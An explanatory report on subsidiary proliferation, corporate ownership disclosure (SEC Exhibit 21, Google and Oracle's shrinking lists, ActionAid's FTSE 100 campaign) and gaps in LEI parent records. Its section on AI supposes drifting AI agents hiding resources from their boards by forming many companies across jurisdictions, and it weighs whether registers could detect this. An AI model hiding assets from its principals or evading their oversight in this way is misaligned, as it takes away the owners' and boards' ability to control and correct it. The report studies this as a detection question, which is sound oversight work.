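# Subsidiary Proliferation and Corporate Ownership Records as Signs of a Hidden Organization

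## Legal entities, subsidiaries and who can see them

A corporate group is a parent company and the companies it controls, called subsidiaries. Most large businesses take this form. The parent has the well-known name and the listed shares, while dozens or hundreds of subsidiaries own the buildings, employ the staff and borrow the money. Using public data up to the end of 2023, the OECD (2025) matched over 130,000 subsidiaries to the world's 500 largest multinationals. The average is about 260 each, but the number varies widely. The chipmaker Intel had 94 subsidiaries across 27 jurisdictions, while its rival Nvidia, worth several times as much on the stock market, had 13 in seven.

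Tax officials, creditors, journalists and researchers try to map such groups from outside. They use subsidiary lists in annual reports, company registers (the official lists of companies formed in a country or state), databases of identification codes and, occasionally, leaked files. Some also treat a visible feature of the structure, such as a sudden increase in new companies, as an opacity signal, meaning evidence that somebody is hiding something. The strength of this evidence depends on what ordinary groups look like and on exactly who lacks information about the structure.

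### How one company controls another

A legal entity is anyone or anything that the law recognizes as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own right. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) counts human beings, corporations, partnerships and trusts as legal entities, but not ships, animals or, less obviously, corporate groups. Nobody can sign a contract with a group, only with one of the companies in it. In writing about corporate structure, the term usually means only organizations that the law treats as separate from their owners.

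The legal separation between a company and its owners protects both. Limited liability keeps the company's creditors away from the owners' other property. *Rise of the Firm*, by Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, uses the term "entity shielding" for the reverse protection, which keeps the owners' personal creditors away from the company's assets.

A subsidiary is a legal entity that another entity, its parent, controls. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) sets out the accounting test for control that applies to listed companies in Europe and many other places. The parent must have power over the activities that significantly affect the other company's returns, its own returns must vary with that company's performance, and it must be able to use its power to change its own returns. In the simplest case, the parent has control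 because it holds most of the votes. But a contract can also give control to a company that holds few or no shares, so an outsider who looks only at shareholdings may miss a subsidiary.

In an imaginary group, Parent, a British company with shares on the stock exchange, owns all of Shops, which is also British, and all of Holding, which is Dutch. Holding owns all of Brands, another Dutch company, and 60 percent of Solar, in Spain. A woman named Vega is a director of both Brands and Solar. A drawing of these connections is called an entity graph. It has six points, one for each company and one for Vega, with four lines for ownership and two for directorships.

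Parent controls Solar through Holding and has a claim on 60 percent of its profits. If Parent also held only 60 percent of Holding, its claim on Solar's profits would shrink to 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), but it could still outvote the other shareholders at both levels. The lines to Vega are weaker evidence of control. Under the accounting standard, shared managers may suggest control when other facts support it, but they do not establish it.

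Researchers also use minor details to link related companies. The OECD linked Spotify's Danish company to its Swedish parent because the Danish register lists a contact address that ends in spotify.com. The platform's latest release, described in the OECD's *Why do multinational enterprises matter?* (2026), adds identifiers found in the code of company websites.

### What the group's accounts show and leave out

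Each company in the group keeps its own books. Parent must also publish consolidated accounts, which present all five companies as if they were one business. Suppose Shops pays Brands €10 million a year for the use of a trade name. Shops records a cost and Brands records income, but the consolidated accounts leave out both entries because the money stayed within the group. If these entries were included, Parent could inflate its sales by selling the same goods back and forth among its own subsidiaries.

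Consolidated accounts leave out a group's internal structure along with its internal payments. The €10 million payment moved profit from Britain to the Netherlands, possibly saving tax, but a reader of the accounts would not see it.

That reader might not learn that Brands exists, either. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 12 Disclosure of Interests in Other Entities* (2011) requires enough information for readers to understand the composition of the group, but it requires a name, location and summary figures only for subsidiaries in which outside owners have a material stake. In the example, that means Solar at most. Parent may group the rest together if this does not obscure useful information, though it must disclose significant limits on moving cash between the companies. Investment funds, by contrast, do not consolidate most of the companies they control,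 but they must name every one they leave out. National laws add other requirements, with very uneven results.

### Why groups have so many entities

Most reasons for creating subsidiaries are mundane. *External and Internal Asset Partitioning* (Hansmann and Squire, 2016) lists several, starting with keeping one set of assets away from the creditors of another. If Solar's panels catch fire and the claims exceed everything Solar owns, the claimants cannot normally take the stock from Shops. Courts sometimes disregard this separation and make a parent company pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

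How readily courts hold a parent company liable for its subsidiaries seems to affect how finely groups divide themselves. Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi (2023), in *Managing risk in corporate groups*, argue that where parents rarely have to pay, groups can contain risk better by turning more of their units into separate companies. An earlier summary of their research, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Enterprise Liability and the Organization of Production Across Countries* (2018), compared countries by how easily courts reach the parent. Moving from Britain, where it is hardest, to Germany, where it is easiest, was associated with 16 percent fewer subsidiaries for groups of the same size. Groups were also more divided in industries with more to lose. Comparisons between countries cannot rule out every other cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if a good share of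 the world's subsidiaries exist because of fear of lawsuits, with no wish for secrecy.

Other subsidiaries exist because of regulation. A bank or insurer that wants to do business in a new country often needs a local company to hold the licence. Still others exist for tax reasons, and some of these have little or no activity. In 2014 the committee that interprets the IFRS standards considered subsidiaries that had no activity and whose sole purpose was to reduce the tax that a fund's investors paid. The committee treated them as an accounting question, though such a company would fit the usual description of a shell company, a legal entity with no staff or operations of its own.

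Other entities exist to hold a single asset. A financier who leases an aircraft to an airline may put it in a company with no other property, whose only rights are to collect the rent and keep whatever the aircraft is worth when the lease ends. This special purpose entity keeps the debts on that aircraft separate from everyone else's. A lessor that buys forty aircraft may form forty such companies in a few months. A separate company also makes a business easier to sell, because a buyer who takes the shares gets all its contracts together.

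Companies also accumulate subsidiaries through acquisitions, because each target brings its own and closing them takes work that is easy to put off. Nadya Britton, who writes on corporate tax for Thomson Reuters, advises frequent acquirers to clear out entities routinely and notes that fast-growing multinationals can struggle to keep track of what they own. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, had thousands of entities.

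A high subsidiary count can also overstate how divided a group is. *The New Corporate Web* (2015) describes how one company's assets often serve as collateral for another's debts, and how a single bank may lend to nearly every company in the group. The legal separation between subsidiaries hardly matters to that bank, but it may prevent a customer with a claim against one subsidiary from collecting from the others.

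### Hidden from whom

Parent has thousands of shareholders, but most companies have identifiable owners, and investigators usually want to find the person at the end of the ownership chain, called the beneficial owner. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines the beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the entity (quoted in LoPucki). A company can therefore never be a beneficial owner. If a woman owns company A, A owns B, and B owns C, she is the beneficial owner of C, although C's list of shareholders doesn't include her.

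Now suppose that a shell company holds the other 40 percent of Solar, and that Vega owns the shell. Vega would then be a director of two companies in the group with a private stake in one of them. Whether that stake is hidden depends on who is looking.

The public may well have no way to find out, because many registers do not publish beneficial owners. The international standard does not require publication, only that "competent authorities" can get the information in time. If Vega reported her stake to a register that only officials can read, she has hidden it from journalists but not from the government.

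Hiding a company's ownership from the authorities is harder, though in some places only slightly. Writing in 2018, LoPucki found that most American states registered companies without asking who owned them, so they had no ownership records to give police. Where records do exist, investigators may find that a company's shareholders are other companies registered in other countries. A nominee director, who lends a name and acts on someone else's instructions, makes it harder still to tell who is in control. LoPucki also describes an experiment in which researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that form companies. From the replies, they concluded that almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

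Authorities can fail to see a corporate structure even when no one is hiding it. The British statistics office would have records of Parent and Shops, the Dutch office would have Holding and Brands, and the Spanish office would have Solar, but none would have the whole group. According to the OECD, confidentiality rules often stop such offices from sharing what they hold.

The remaining audience is the organization's own principals, chiefly its owners and board, who are meant to direct it and on whose behalf it is meant to act. Even they may not know what they own, and the law has not always helped them find out. Half a century ago the American legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg warned that because shareholders of a parent hold no shares in its subsidiaries, their usual rights might not extend to the subsidiaries, even when most of the business took place there. *The New Corporate Law of Corporate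 Groups* (2023), by Mariana Pargendler, a law professor in São Paulo, traces what followed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In 2000 only one American state let a parent's shareholders inspect the books of subsidiaries. Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, gave them that right in 2003 in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron, without requiring them to show fraud or abuse. By 2020 the gap had largely closed in the United States.

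A right to inspect is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask for, and ordinary neglect can leave a board in that position. The accounting firm Deloitte warns clients that someone may come across an old entity and ask "why did we form this?" The advisory firm Kroll (2023) lists, as one reason to simplify a corporate structure, that outside directors or the audit committee are asking why it is the way it is.

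A company can be hidden from one of these audiences and known to another. A drug trafficker who buys an anonymous company hides it from the police but knows everything about it. Managers can keep a side business from their board even if they form it in an open register under their own names, as long as the board never thinks to search there. So a leak that exposes a thousand secret companies proves that the public did not know about them, and may prove that tax inspectors did not know. It is not evidence of whether the owners knew, and they usually did, since they had bought the companies.

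### The claim about AI

*AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today article for anti-money-laundering professionals, points out that until now a human has always been behind the misuse of a company. That may change with AI-run organizations, in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whether or not humans still own them. The claim under test is that if the systems in such an organization drift, meaning that they come to pursue ends its principals did not choose, the drift would show up early in company records as a rapid rise in the number of entities that no one can explain.

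The first reason to take subsidiary proliferation seriously is that legal entities cost little to form. LoPucki argued that an algorithm could quickly and legally generate any number of them, and cited places that would form one within an hour or for as little as seventy dollars. AI agents have since begun forming companies, and Fortune (2026) presents a proposal in Delaware for a legal form designed for them.

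The systems would also have a motive to create companies. Whatever an AI agent is trying to do, it needs resources, above all computing power, and a legal entity can own them. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, uses this point to argue for giving AI agents companies, since assets listed under a company's name are visible to the law and can be seized. But the agent's principals may not see those assets. The board can take back money in a subsidiary it reviews each quarter, so the agent's money is safer in a company the board has never heard of, and the paperwork need not lead back to the board. Knobel, in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, notes that the person who told an AI to make money might own nothing in the company it creates.

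A single hidden company would be easy to lose, so the claim predicts a burst of new ones. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning companies that algorithms control. An algorithm with a company in only one of them has a 10 percent chance of keeping it. With a company in all ten, it would keep one on average, and if the ten decisions are independent, its chance of keeping at least one is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Spreading assets across many entities reduces the risk of losing them all, but in most countries each new entity leaves a dated entry in a register. An outsider could therefore notice the pattern before the principals did, and before it caused any harm.

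The claim holds only if two things are true. First, when drift occurs, AI systems that want to hide assets from their principals must do it by forming many new entities in places where records exist. Second, unexplained growth in the number of entities must be rare otherwise. Acquisitions, aircraft leases and changes in tax law can all add dozens of entities, so the second condition depends heavily on what counts as "unexplained" and on whether someone outside the organization can tell one cause from another.

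## Google, Oracle and the FTSE 100: subsidiary lists under public scrutiny

Outsiders who want to know what an American company owns usually start with Exhibit 21, a list of subsidiaries. US listed companies attach it to the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The list is free and comes out every year, and academics, reporters and campaigners have all relied on it. But it can change a great deal while the company stays the same. Around 2010, Google and Oracle each dropped nearly every name from their lists, though most of the missing subsidiaries were still active.

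### What a company may leave out

Item 601(b)(21) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, requires a company to list in the exhibit all its subsidiaries, the state or country where each is incorporated or organized, and the names they do business under. The company may omit some subsidiaries if those left out, "considered in the aggregate as a single subsidiary," would not be significant at the end of the year.

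A subsidiary is significant if it exceeds 10 percent of the group on any one of three measures: what the rest of the group has invested in it or lent to it, its assets, or its income. Since the SEC revised these tests in 2020, a subsidiary with material revenue meets the income test only if it also exceeds 10 percent of the group's revenue, so a very profitable subsidiary with modest sales may not be significant on that test.

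In a group with assets of 100, one subsidiary might hold 60, another 30, and 40 small ones a combined 8, with the parent holding the other 2. If investments, revenue and income follow the same proportions, the company must name the two large subsidiaries but may omit all 40 small ones, because together they make up only 8 percent. It could lawfully omit 400 small ones with the same combined share. If that share grew to 12 percent, the company would have to name enough of them to bring the unnamed remainder down to 10 percent, and it could choose which.

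The rule limits how much of a group's business can be left off the list, but not how many companies can. Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues (2018), in a draft of *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure*, calculate that a proper list should account for at least 90 percent of a group's assets and income. That is a fair standard for investors who want to know where the money is, but it is close to useless for spotting a burst of small new entities, because the rule lets a company omit forty new shell companies with modest bank balances.

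Another exemption covers wholly owned subsidiaries in the same line of business, such as chain stores. The company must at least state how many it has omitted at home and how many abroad. Banks, insurers and other federally regulated subsidiaries do not qualify.

Schulke (2004) petitioned the SEC in *Request for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 1-02(w) under Regulation S-X* to require companies to name every subsidiary, whatever its size. He had seen the need for this while working at a newswire that covered SEC filings. The SEC has kept the 10 percent threshold.

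Banks show how much difference the threshold can make, because they also report to the Federal Reserve, which asks for a fuller list than the SEC does. Citizens for Tax Justice, an American campaign group, compared the two sets of filings for 2015. Citigroup and Bank of America each reported 21 offshore subsidiaries to the SEC, but they reported 140 and 109 respectively to the Federal Reserve. Across 27 financial firms, the Federal Reserve total was more than seven times the SEC total. The group called this under-reporting, but the gap is not evidence that any bank broke a rule, since the two regulators ask for different lists and both counts can be correct. The ratio may not apply to other companies, because banks have their own reasons for forming subsidiaries.

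### Google's missing subsidiaries

Google's *List of Subsidiaries of Registrant*, filed in 2010, has 117 names. Eighty-one of the subsidiaries are outside the United States, including two in Bermuda and one in the Netherlands Antilles. Fifty have "Google" in the name, and one is called 3147015 Nova Scotia Company. Many of the others came with businesses that Google had bought, including YouTube, Android and 15 companies whose names begin with "DoubleClick", after an advertising firm.

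Gramlich and Whiteaker-Poe (2013), in an abstract that the Tax Justice Network quotes, found that 98 percent of Google's subsidiaries and 99 percent of Oracle's disappeared from the companies' subsidiary lists between 2009 and 2010. They searched company registers for the missing names and found that at least 65 percent of the missing subsidiaries were still active when the companies filed their 2010 lists. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could search only the registers that were open to them.

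Press coverage at the time also found companies listing far fewer subsidiaries. An article that a reader posted on Mutual Fund Observer, a website for investors, reported that Oracle listed more than 400 subsidiaries in its 2010 report and eight by 2012, five of them in Ireland. This puts Oracle's cut slightly later than the academic paper does. Google's list was down to two, both Irish, and the delivery company FedEx had cut its list from more than 150 to 23 a year or so earlier.

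None of this was necessarily illegal. The 117 names on Google's long list probably included dozens that the rule had never required, and a company may stop volunteering information at any time. But anyone using the exhibit to measure the size of Google's structure would have recorded a collapse that never happened. If Google had gone back to the long list the following year, it would have appeared to gain 115 subsidiaries in 12 months, the sort of burst that counts as a warning under the claim about AI-run organizations.

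Google's present parent company, Alphabet, still files a very short list. Its *Subsidiaries of the Registrant* (2026), filed in February, lists Google LLC, XXVI Holdings Inc. and Alphabet Capital US LLC, all in Delaware. The SEC's definition measures a subsidiary together with its own subsidiaries, which may be why a global group's list includes no foreign companies. The 117 names from 2010 also include a Google LLC, but it is probably not the same company, because the parent in 2010 was Google Inc., which became an LLC in 2017.

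By contrast, *Google's hidden empire* (2025) reports more than 6,000 companies that Google has acquired, supported or invested in, according to the abstract reprinted on beSpacific. Most of these would not be subsidiaries, because an investment or a grant does not normally bring control. Both three and 6,000 are defensible counts of "Google's companies", but neither is the number of legal entities that Alphabet controls.

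### What the tax authority already knew

Whether a short list breaks the rule depends on the size of the subsidiaries it omits, which outsiders normally cannot find out. Dyreng and his three co-authors found out from confidential tax returns. They could use the returns because one of them worked full time for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and two others became IRS employees under a special agreement.

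An American company must send the IRS a Form 5471 for each foreign corporation it controls, giving the subsidiary's country, balance sheet, income and the parent's share of ownership. Companies have good reason to file it. A missing form brings a fine of $10,000 per subsidiary per year and, much worse, leaves the company's whole tax return open to audit until the form arrives. Filing also reveals nothing to the public, because the IRS keeps the form secret. By contrast, the researchers knew of no case of the SEC fining anyone for leaving a significant subsidiary off Exhibit 21.

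They compared the two sources by country rather than by name, because companies spell the names differently and no common code connects them. For each company, country and year, they checked the tax forms for a subsidiary with more than 10 percent of the group's assets. A computer program then searched the exhibit for the country's name. If the forms showed a large subsidiary in Bermuda, for example, and the exhibit did not mention Bermuda, they counted an omission.

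In the 2018 draft, which covers 2005 to 2013, Dyreng and colleagues found omissions in about 0.6 percent of more than 125,000 combinations of company, country and year. The rate was 1.56 percent in tax havens and 0.31 percent elsewhere. These rates are low partly because few companies have more than a handful of countries that each hold a tenth of their assets. But 15 percent of the companies left out a significant subsidiary at least once. Discussing the published version in *Majority of Publicly Traded U.S. Multinational Firms Use Tax Havens*, an interview with Duke University's business school, Dyreng said that about 8 percent of filings make a company look as if it has no tax haven operations when it does.

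Companies were roughly twice as likely to omit a subsidiary if it was in a tax haven, other things being equal. The effect was about three times as strong in havens that offer little besides tax advantages, such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, as in havens with real economies, such as Ireland and Singapore. The omission rate for havens also rose over the period, from about 1.5 percent to over 2 percent, while the rate for other countries stayed flat. Companies with a large, well-known auditor omitted fewer subsidiaries.

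Companies that appeared in more news articles left more subsidiaries off their lists, but only subsidiaries in tax havens. Newspapers do read these exhibits. The researchers traced 821 downloads to media organizations between 2004 and 2013, including 294 to the New York Times. Company size does not seem to explain the link with press coverage, because larger companies left out fewer subsidiaries once the researchers took coverage into account. The link is still only a correlation, and reporters may write more about companies that already have something to hide.

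These methods would miss many omissions. The tax forms cover only corporations, so a partnership would not show up. The researchers could apply the asset test but not the other two. A company that listed one small Irish subsidiary and left out a very large one would not be flagged, because Ireland was on its list.

According to the draft, some firms "will even break the law to conceal certain entities on their Exhibit 21." The published version, *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2020), uses tax data for 2006 to 2015 and concludes that most firms comply and that for most purposes the exhibit is a reasonable guide to where significant subsidiaries are. The two statements are compatible, but the second is the better basis for deciding how far to trust a list. It covers only the locations of significant subsidiaries, so a company can comply fully without disclosing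 how many entities it has.

Companies that leave out a significant subsidiary seem more likely to have other problems. In the draft, about a third of the companies had corrected their published accounts at some point. The rate was roughly 41 percent among companies with an omission and 32 percent among the rest, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. An omission is some evidence of opacity, but most companies with one had not corrected their accounts. The draft also cites research by Herbert, Olligs and Overesch, who found lower tax rates at companies whose lists had shrunk sharply.

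The researchers could detect the omitted subsidiaries only because the companies had declared them, with full accounts, to the IRS. The SEC, which has no legal access to tax returns, did not know about them, and neither did the public. Managers knew because their own staff had prepared the forms.

Shareholders are a harder case because they are among the principals of a listed company but rely on much the same documents as everyone else. Dyreng pointed out in the interview that they might be happy with a low tax bill and still want to know which countries their money was in. The researchers also found more omissions in politically risky countries, where a shareholder could lose an investment to a change of government. The owners therefore lacked information about where large assets were, but management had it, so this was very different from a structure that nobody in charge could see.

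### ActionAid and the FTSE 100

Britain had a stricter rule, but for some years companies were less likely to follow it. The Companies Act 2006 required them to name every subsidiary, however small. In 2010 the anti-poverty charity ActionAid checked the filings of the FTSE 100, the hundred most valuable companies on the London Stock Exchange, and found that about half had not done so. Many had promised in their annual report to attach the full list to another filing but never did.

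ActionAid wanted the subsidiary lists so that it could embarrass companies about their tax havens. It reported the offenders to Companies House, the British company register, and asked it to enforce the law. It also warned the companies that it would publicize their failure to comply. It already had some idea of what was missing because it had staff in countries where British companies had undeclared operations. The minister for business opened an investigation, and within two years nearly every company had produced a list. The maximum initial fine was £1,000 for the company and for each responsible officer, too little to deter a FTSE 100 company.

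*Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2016) used the campaign as a natural experiment. Companies that had withheld their subsidiary lists came under pressure that the others largely escaped, so the study compared changes in the two groups' effective tax rates (tax as a share of pre-tax profit), a method called difference-in-differences. The details that follow come from the working paper, Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2014), which had data on 72 companies from 1997 to 2012. Of these companies, 34 had been non-compliant.

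After the campaign, the non-compliant companies' tax rates rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to those of the compliant companies, or about £23 million more in tax for a typical company. The gap appeared in each year from 2010 to 2012 but not in 2008 or 2009, which fits the timing of the campaign. The estimate came down before publication, and *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) gives the 2016 article's figure as about 2.7 points, or around £17 million on the same profits.

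The non-compliant companies' rates hardly moved relative to the top British tax rate, averaging 0.4 points below it before the campaign and 0.6 points below it afterwards. The compliant companies' rates went from 2.7 points above the top rate to 2.0 points below. Tax rates were falling for both groups because the government was cutting the top rate, but they fell less for the companies that ActionAid had singled out. The researchers interpret this as those companies giving up tax savings that they would otherwise have made. That is plausible, but it depends on the compliant companies being a good guide to what the others would have done without the campaign.

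The gap might have another cause. Britain stopped taxing most foreign dividends in July 2009, which would help companies with many foreign subsidiaries. The researchers answer that its effect should have appeared in 2009, when the two groups were still moving together. The sample of 72 companies is also small, though removing those with unusual results did not alter the finding.

The companies also became less inclined to use tax havens. Between 2010 and 2011, a new subsidiary was less likely to be in a haven if its parent company had previously withheld its list. The tax effect was concentrated among companies that reduced the share of their subsidiaries in havens, especially small islands. But nobody had complete lists for the non-compliant companies from before the campaign, so the comparison starts after the pressure had begun. If some of these companies closed their most embarrassing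 subsidiaries before handing over their first list, the data would not include those subsidiaries.

Investors also seem to have cared. In October 2011 ActionAid published *Addicted to Tax Havens*, which reported that 98 of the FTSE 100 companies had subsidiaries in tax havens. Over three days, shares in the companies that had originally withheld their subsidiary lists did about 0.9 percent worse than the market. ActionAid counted Ireland as a haven and did not try to separate companies that were there for tax reasons from those that made or sold things there, so the figure of 98 is weak evidence of tax avoidance.

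### Why the lists shrank in one country and grew in the other

Large companies in both countries were trying to stay out of the newspapers and had little to fear from fines. The two countries differed mainly in what the companies' critics could prove.

American reporters wrote about the subsidiaries that companies listed, so the safest response was to take those names off the list, which the 10 percent rule usually allowed. Dyreng had posted his subsidiary data publicly online, and he recalls that a company's list would sometimes shrink drastically after bad publicity. If asked, the company could say that the missing subsidiaries had never been significant. Even when this was false, only the IRS had the figures to show it, and it could not disclose them.

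ActionAid attacked companies for not listing their subsidiaries. British law required them to name every one, so anyone could confirm a breach by looking at the filing. Companies had to publish the names to end the complaint. After that, they could reduce the number of embarrassing names on the list only by having fewer such subsidiaries.

The same pressure can therefore lengthen or shorten a list, so the list's length alone is a poor sign of whether a company has become more secretive. A reader would also need to know which rule applied and what the company's critics had been saying that year.

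Differences in tax law mattered too. Britain had no equivalent of Form 5471. Its tax authority could demand a list of subsidiaries during an investigation, but companies did not have to send one routinely. So the British lists may have contained information that was new to tax inspectors, in Britain and in the countries where the subsidiaries operated, while the American lists would have contained none. Without a routine filing to compare them with, nobody has been able to check the British lists for completeness as Dyreng and his colleagues checked the American ones.

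The comparison is limited because the American evidence covers many companies over a decade with no clear before and after, while the British evidence comes from one campaign. The published American study also cites Chen, Schuchard and Stomberg, who found that media scrutiny did not change companies' tax avoidance, so the ActionAid result is not the general rule.

In *A Leak in Paradise*, Bilicka and Traini (2026) studied a harsher form of exposure, the leaking of offshore records. Affected companies reduced their presence in tax havens, but their effective tax rates did not rise, so a fall in the number of haven subsidiaries does not necessarily mean that a company is paying more tax. The companies also appointed more directors, particularly in audit and finance, and paid higher dividends. Bilicka and Traini suggest that shareholders may have worried that managers were diverting money, which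 would make the secrecy partly a matter of what managers had kept from owners.

### Publishing figures as well as names

Under an EU directive agreed in 2021, about 6,000 multinationals with revenue above €750 million are due to publish their profits, taxes and staff numbers by the end of 2026, for each EU country and for places on the EU's lists of problem jurisdictions. These figures should show when a company reports a large share of its profit in a country where it has no employees, whereas a subsidiary list shows only that each subsidiary exists. Tax authorities have received such reports privately since 2016.

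In a paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, Soffe and Incerti asked whether companies changed their behaviour before the figures came out. A company that expects embarrassment in 2026 might start paying more tax earlier, so that its record looks better when reporters first see it. Soffe and Incerti compared taxes actually paid as a share of profit at listed European companies above and below the €750 million threshold from 2019 to 2023.

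The researchers found no overall effect on tax rates across industries. Rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in energy and utilities and in real estate, which had both attracted critical coverage. The rise was concentrated among companies with ESG scores (ratings of their environmental, social and governance record). The researchers treat having a score as a sign that a company cares about its reputation. Large banks' tax rates fell by more than 7 percentage points. Banks are exempt from the directive because an older rule that requires less reporting already covers them.

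The researchers think campaigners had moved on from banks to industries with new figures to study. Transparency International once ran a website that tracked the taxes of Europe's largest banks, and the site's address now leads to a gaming platform.

An overall result of zero with large effects in particular industries calls for some suspicion, because among enough industries a few will move by chance. The results for banks make chance less likely. Their tax rates fell most above the €750 million revenue threshold, even though the directive did not apply to them, and their share prices rose around the time the exemption became public. Most large companies also faced a new global minimum tax at the same time, with the same revenue threshold, which could have raised their tax rates without any campaigning. Banks had to pay the minimum tax too, so it cannot easily explain why their rates fell.

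Soffe and Incerti excluded technology and media companies because some countries introduced special taxes on digital firms in those years, so their results do not show how a company like Google responded. They also do not expect the same results at private companies, which reporters follow less closely.

### The SEC's 2026 review

The United States may be heading towards less disclosure. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that he had ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, aimed at removing immaterial information. The public had until April 13 to comment. The review covers Exhibit 21, which is part of Regulation S-K, but Atkins did not mention the exhibit.

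The SEC's review has so far covered only executive pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) describes a proposal of November 13 to rewrite Item 402, the section on pay. The law firm notes that existing requirements stay in force for now. The proposal does not change the subsidiary list. If the SEC does get to the list, a review meant to remove immaterial detail is unlikely to make companies name all their small subsidiaries, as Schulke wanted in 2004.

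A more modest change would have made the existing lists easier to use. When Dyreng and his colleagues wrote their 2018 draft, the SEC was considering whether companies should list each subsidiary's Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that would let a researcher tell whether the Google LLC on one list was the same company as the Google LLC on another. Alphabet's 2026 list still gives only each subsidiary's name and state.

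## The Legal Entity Identifier and its gaps in recording parent companies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that the SEC considered adding to subsidiary lists, already has a free worldwide database. Anyone can look up a company's code and find its name, its address and, in principle, its parent. The database held 3,416,672 records at the end of August 2026, according to the *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) from GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system. Only 141,155 of those records, about 4 percent, had a link to a parent.

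### Who needs a code and who checks it

Regulators wanted a common code because of the 2008 financial crisis. When Lehman Brothers failed, firms that had traded with its subsidiaries could not work out how much they stood to lose. The consultancy McKinsey, quoted in Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017), attributed this to the lack of a standard system for identifying the other party to a trade. Regulators were no better informed, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Milestone Reached for the Global Initiative to Establish a Legal Entity Identifier* (2012).

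The Regulatory Oversight Committee, which public authorities from around the world formed in January 2013, sets policy for the Legal Entity Identifier system. Forty organizations, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange, issue the codes.

A company needs an LEI only for certain regulated activities, mostly in finance. In Ireland, anyone trading securities has needed one since 2018, according to LEI Ireland's *Legal Entity Identifier Statistics for the Republic of Ireland*. More recently, according to Kech's *The LEI in Numbers* (2026), India's central bank made the code compulsory in March 2026 for all participants in the financial markets it regulates, and Chile's central bank extended its requirement from derivatives to some currency and cross-border transactions. Other rules request a code but don't require it. LEI Worldwide's *Global LEI Regulations Register* (2026) lists the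 EU's rules on digital identity wallets among these.

An applicant supplies its official name, registered address and country of formation, which are known as Level 1 data, or "who is who". The issuer checks these details against a company register or another official source. According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), 87.9 percent of records were fully confirmed in June 2026. For many of the others, such as those of funds and trusts that don't file with a local register, the issuer must rely on what the applicant reports.

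The issuer rechecks the details each year when the entity renews its code. If the entity doesn't renew, the record lapses. By August, 1,195,418 records, or 35 percent, had lapsed. A lapsed code remains valid, as GLEIF's then chief executive, Stephan Wolf, insisted in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs*, but the recorded address and parent may be out of date.

Lapsed records are far too common to be good evidence that a particular company is hiding something. Two offshore centres, Belize and the Seychelles, have some of the highest rates of non-renewal, at 80 and 69 percent, but they have only about 1,000 and 2,000 codes. China has about 100,000 codes and a non-renewal rate of 98 percent.

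### What counts as a parent

Since May 2017 the system has also collected Level 2 data, or "who owns whom". The label is misleading, because entities report which company includes them in its consolidated accounts, which may not be the company that owns their shares. Euronext, the stock exchange operator, defines the direct parent as the lowest-level legal entity that prepares consolidated accounts covering the company, and the ultimate parent as the highest-level one.

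In the imaginary group, Parent owns Holding, which owns 60 percent of Solar. If Solar applies for an LEI, it must report Parent as its ultimate parent. It must also report Holding as its direct parent if Holding prepares consolidated accounts. If Holding does not, the lowest company that consolidates Solar is Parent, so Solar reports Parent as both its direct and ultimate parent, and the reported chain omits Holding.

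Suppose Holding does prepare them. Someone who looks up Solar can follow the link to Holding's record and from there to Parent's. Parent has thousands of shareholders and no company above it, so its record contains a reason for having no parent. Every complete chain ends in a record like this. A record without a parent may therefore belong to the top company in a group, to an independent business, or to a subsidiary whose owner prefers not to appear.

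These records would not identify Vega, the director whose shell company holds the other 40 percent of Solar. The definition of a parent excludes human owners and minority stakes, however large. It also excludes control without consolidation, which is how investment funds hold many of their companies. Solar has to report its parent, but Parent does not have to list its subsidiaries, so a subsidiary with no LEI of its own is missing from the records.

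The committee knew its definition was narrow. Wolf (2016), in *Taking the Next Step*, quotes its view that other aspects of ownership and control "may be highly relevant in later phases". The committee started with accounting rules because they apply to companies of every kind, have become more similar across countries, and are applied under the review of outside auditors. It has since added links between investment funds and their managers, as GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* explains, but has not changed its definition of a parent company.

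### Reasons for not reporting a parent

An entity that reports no parent must choose a reason, called a reporting exception. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists the five reasons now in use, three of which mean that the entity has no parent under the definition.

The reason "natural persons" means that people control the entity, with no company in between that qualifies as a parent. Vega's shell company could truthfully give this reason, and an outsider would learn that somebody controls the company, but not who. A company with a corporate parent could also give it falsely, and an outsider would have little to check because the company wouldn't have to name its supposed owners.

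"No known person" suits a listed company with scattered shareholders. It would be odd for a small private company, though an owner who had split the shares among several nominees might use it to hide that the nominees all followed the same instructions.

"Non-consolidating" means that the company is controlled by an entity that doesn't have to prepare consolidated accounts. This is probably the easiest exception to exploit, because an owner can place a trust or partnership with no such duty above the company and then claim the exception truthfully.

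When a company gives "no LEI" as its reason for not identifying its parent, an outsider can learn that the parent exists but not its name or location. Companies can give this reason even if the parent refuses to get an LEI, so a parent can keep its name out of the database by never applying for one.

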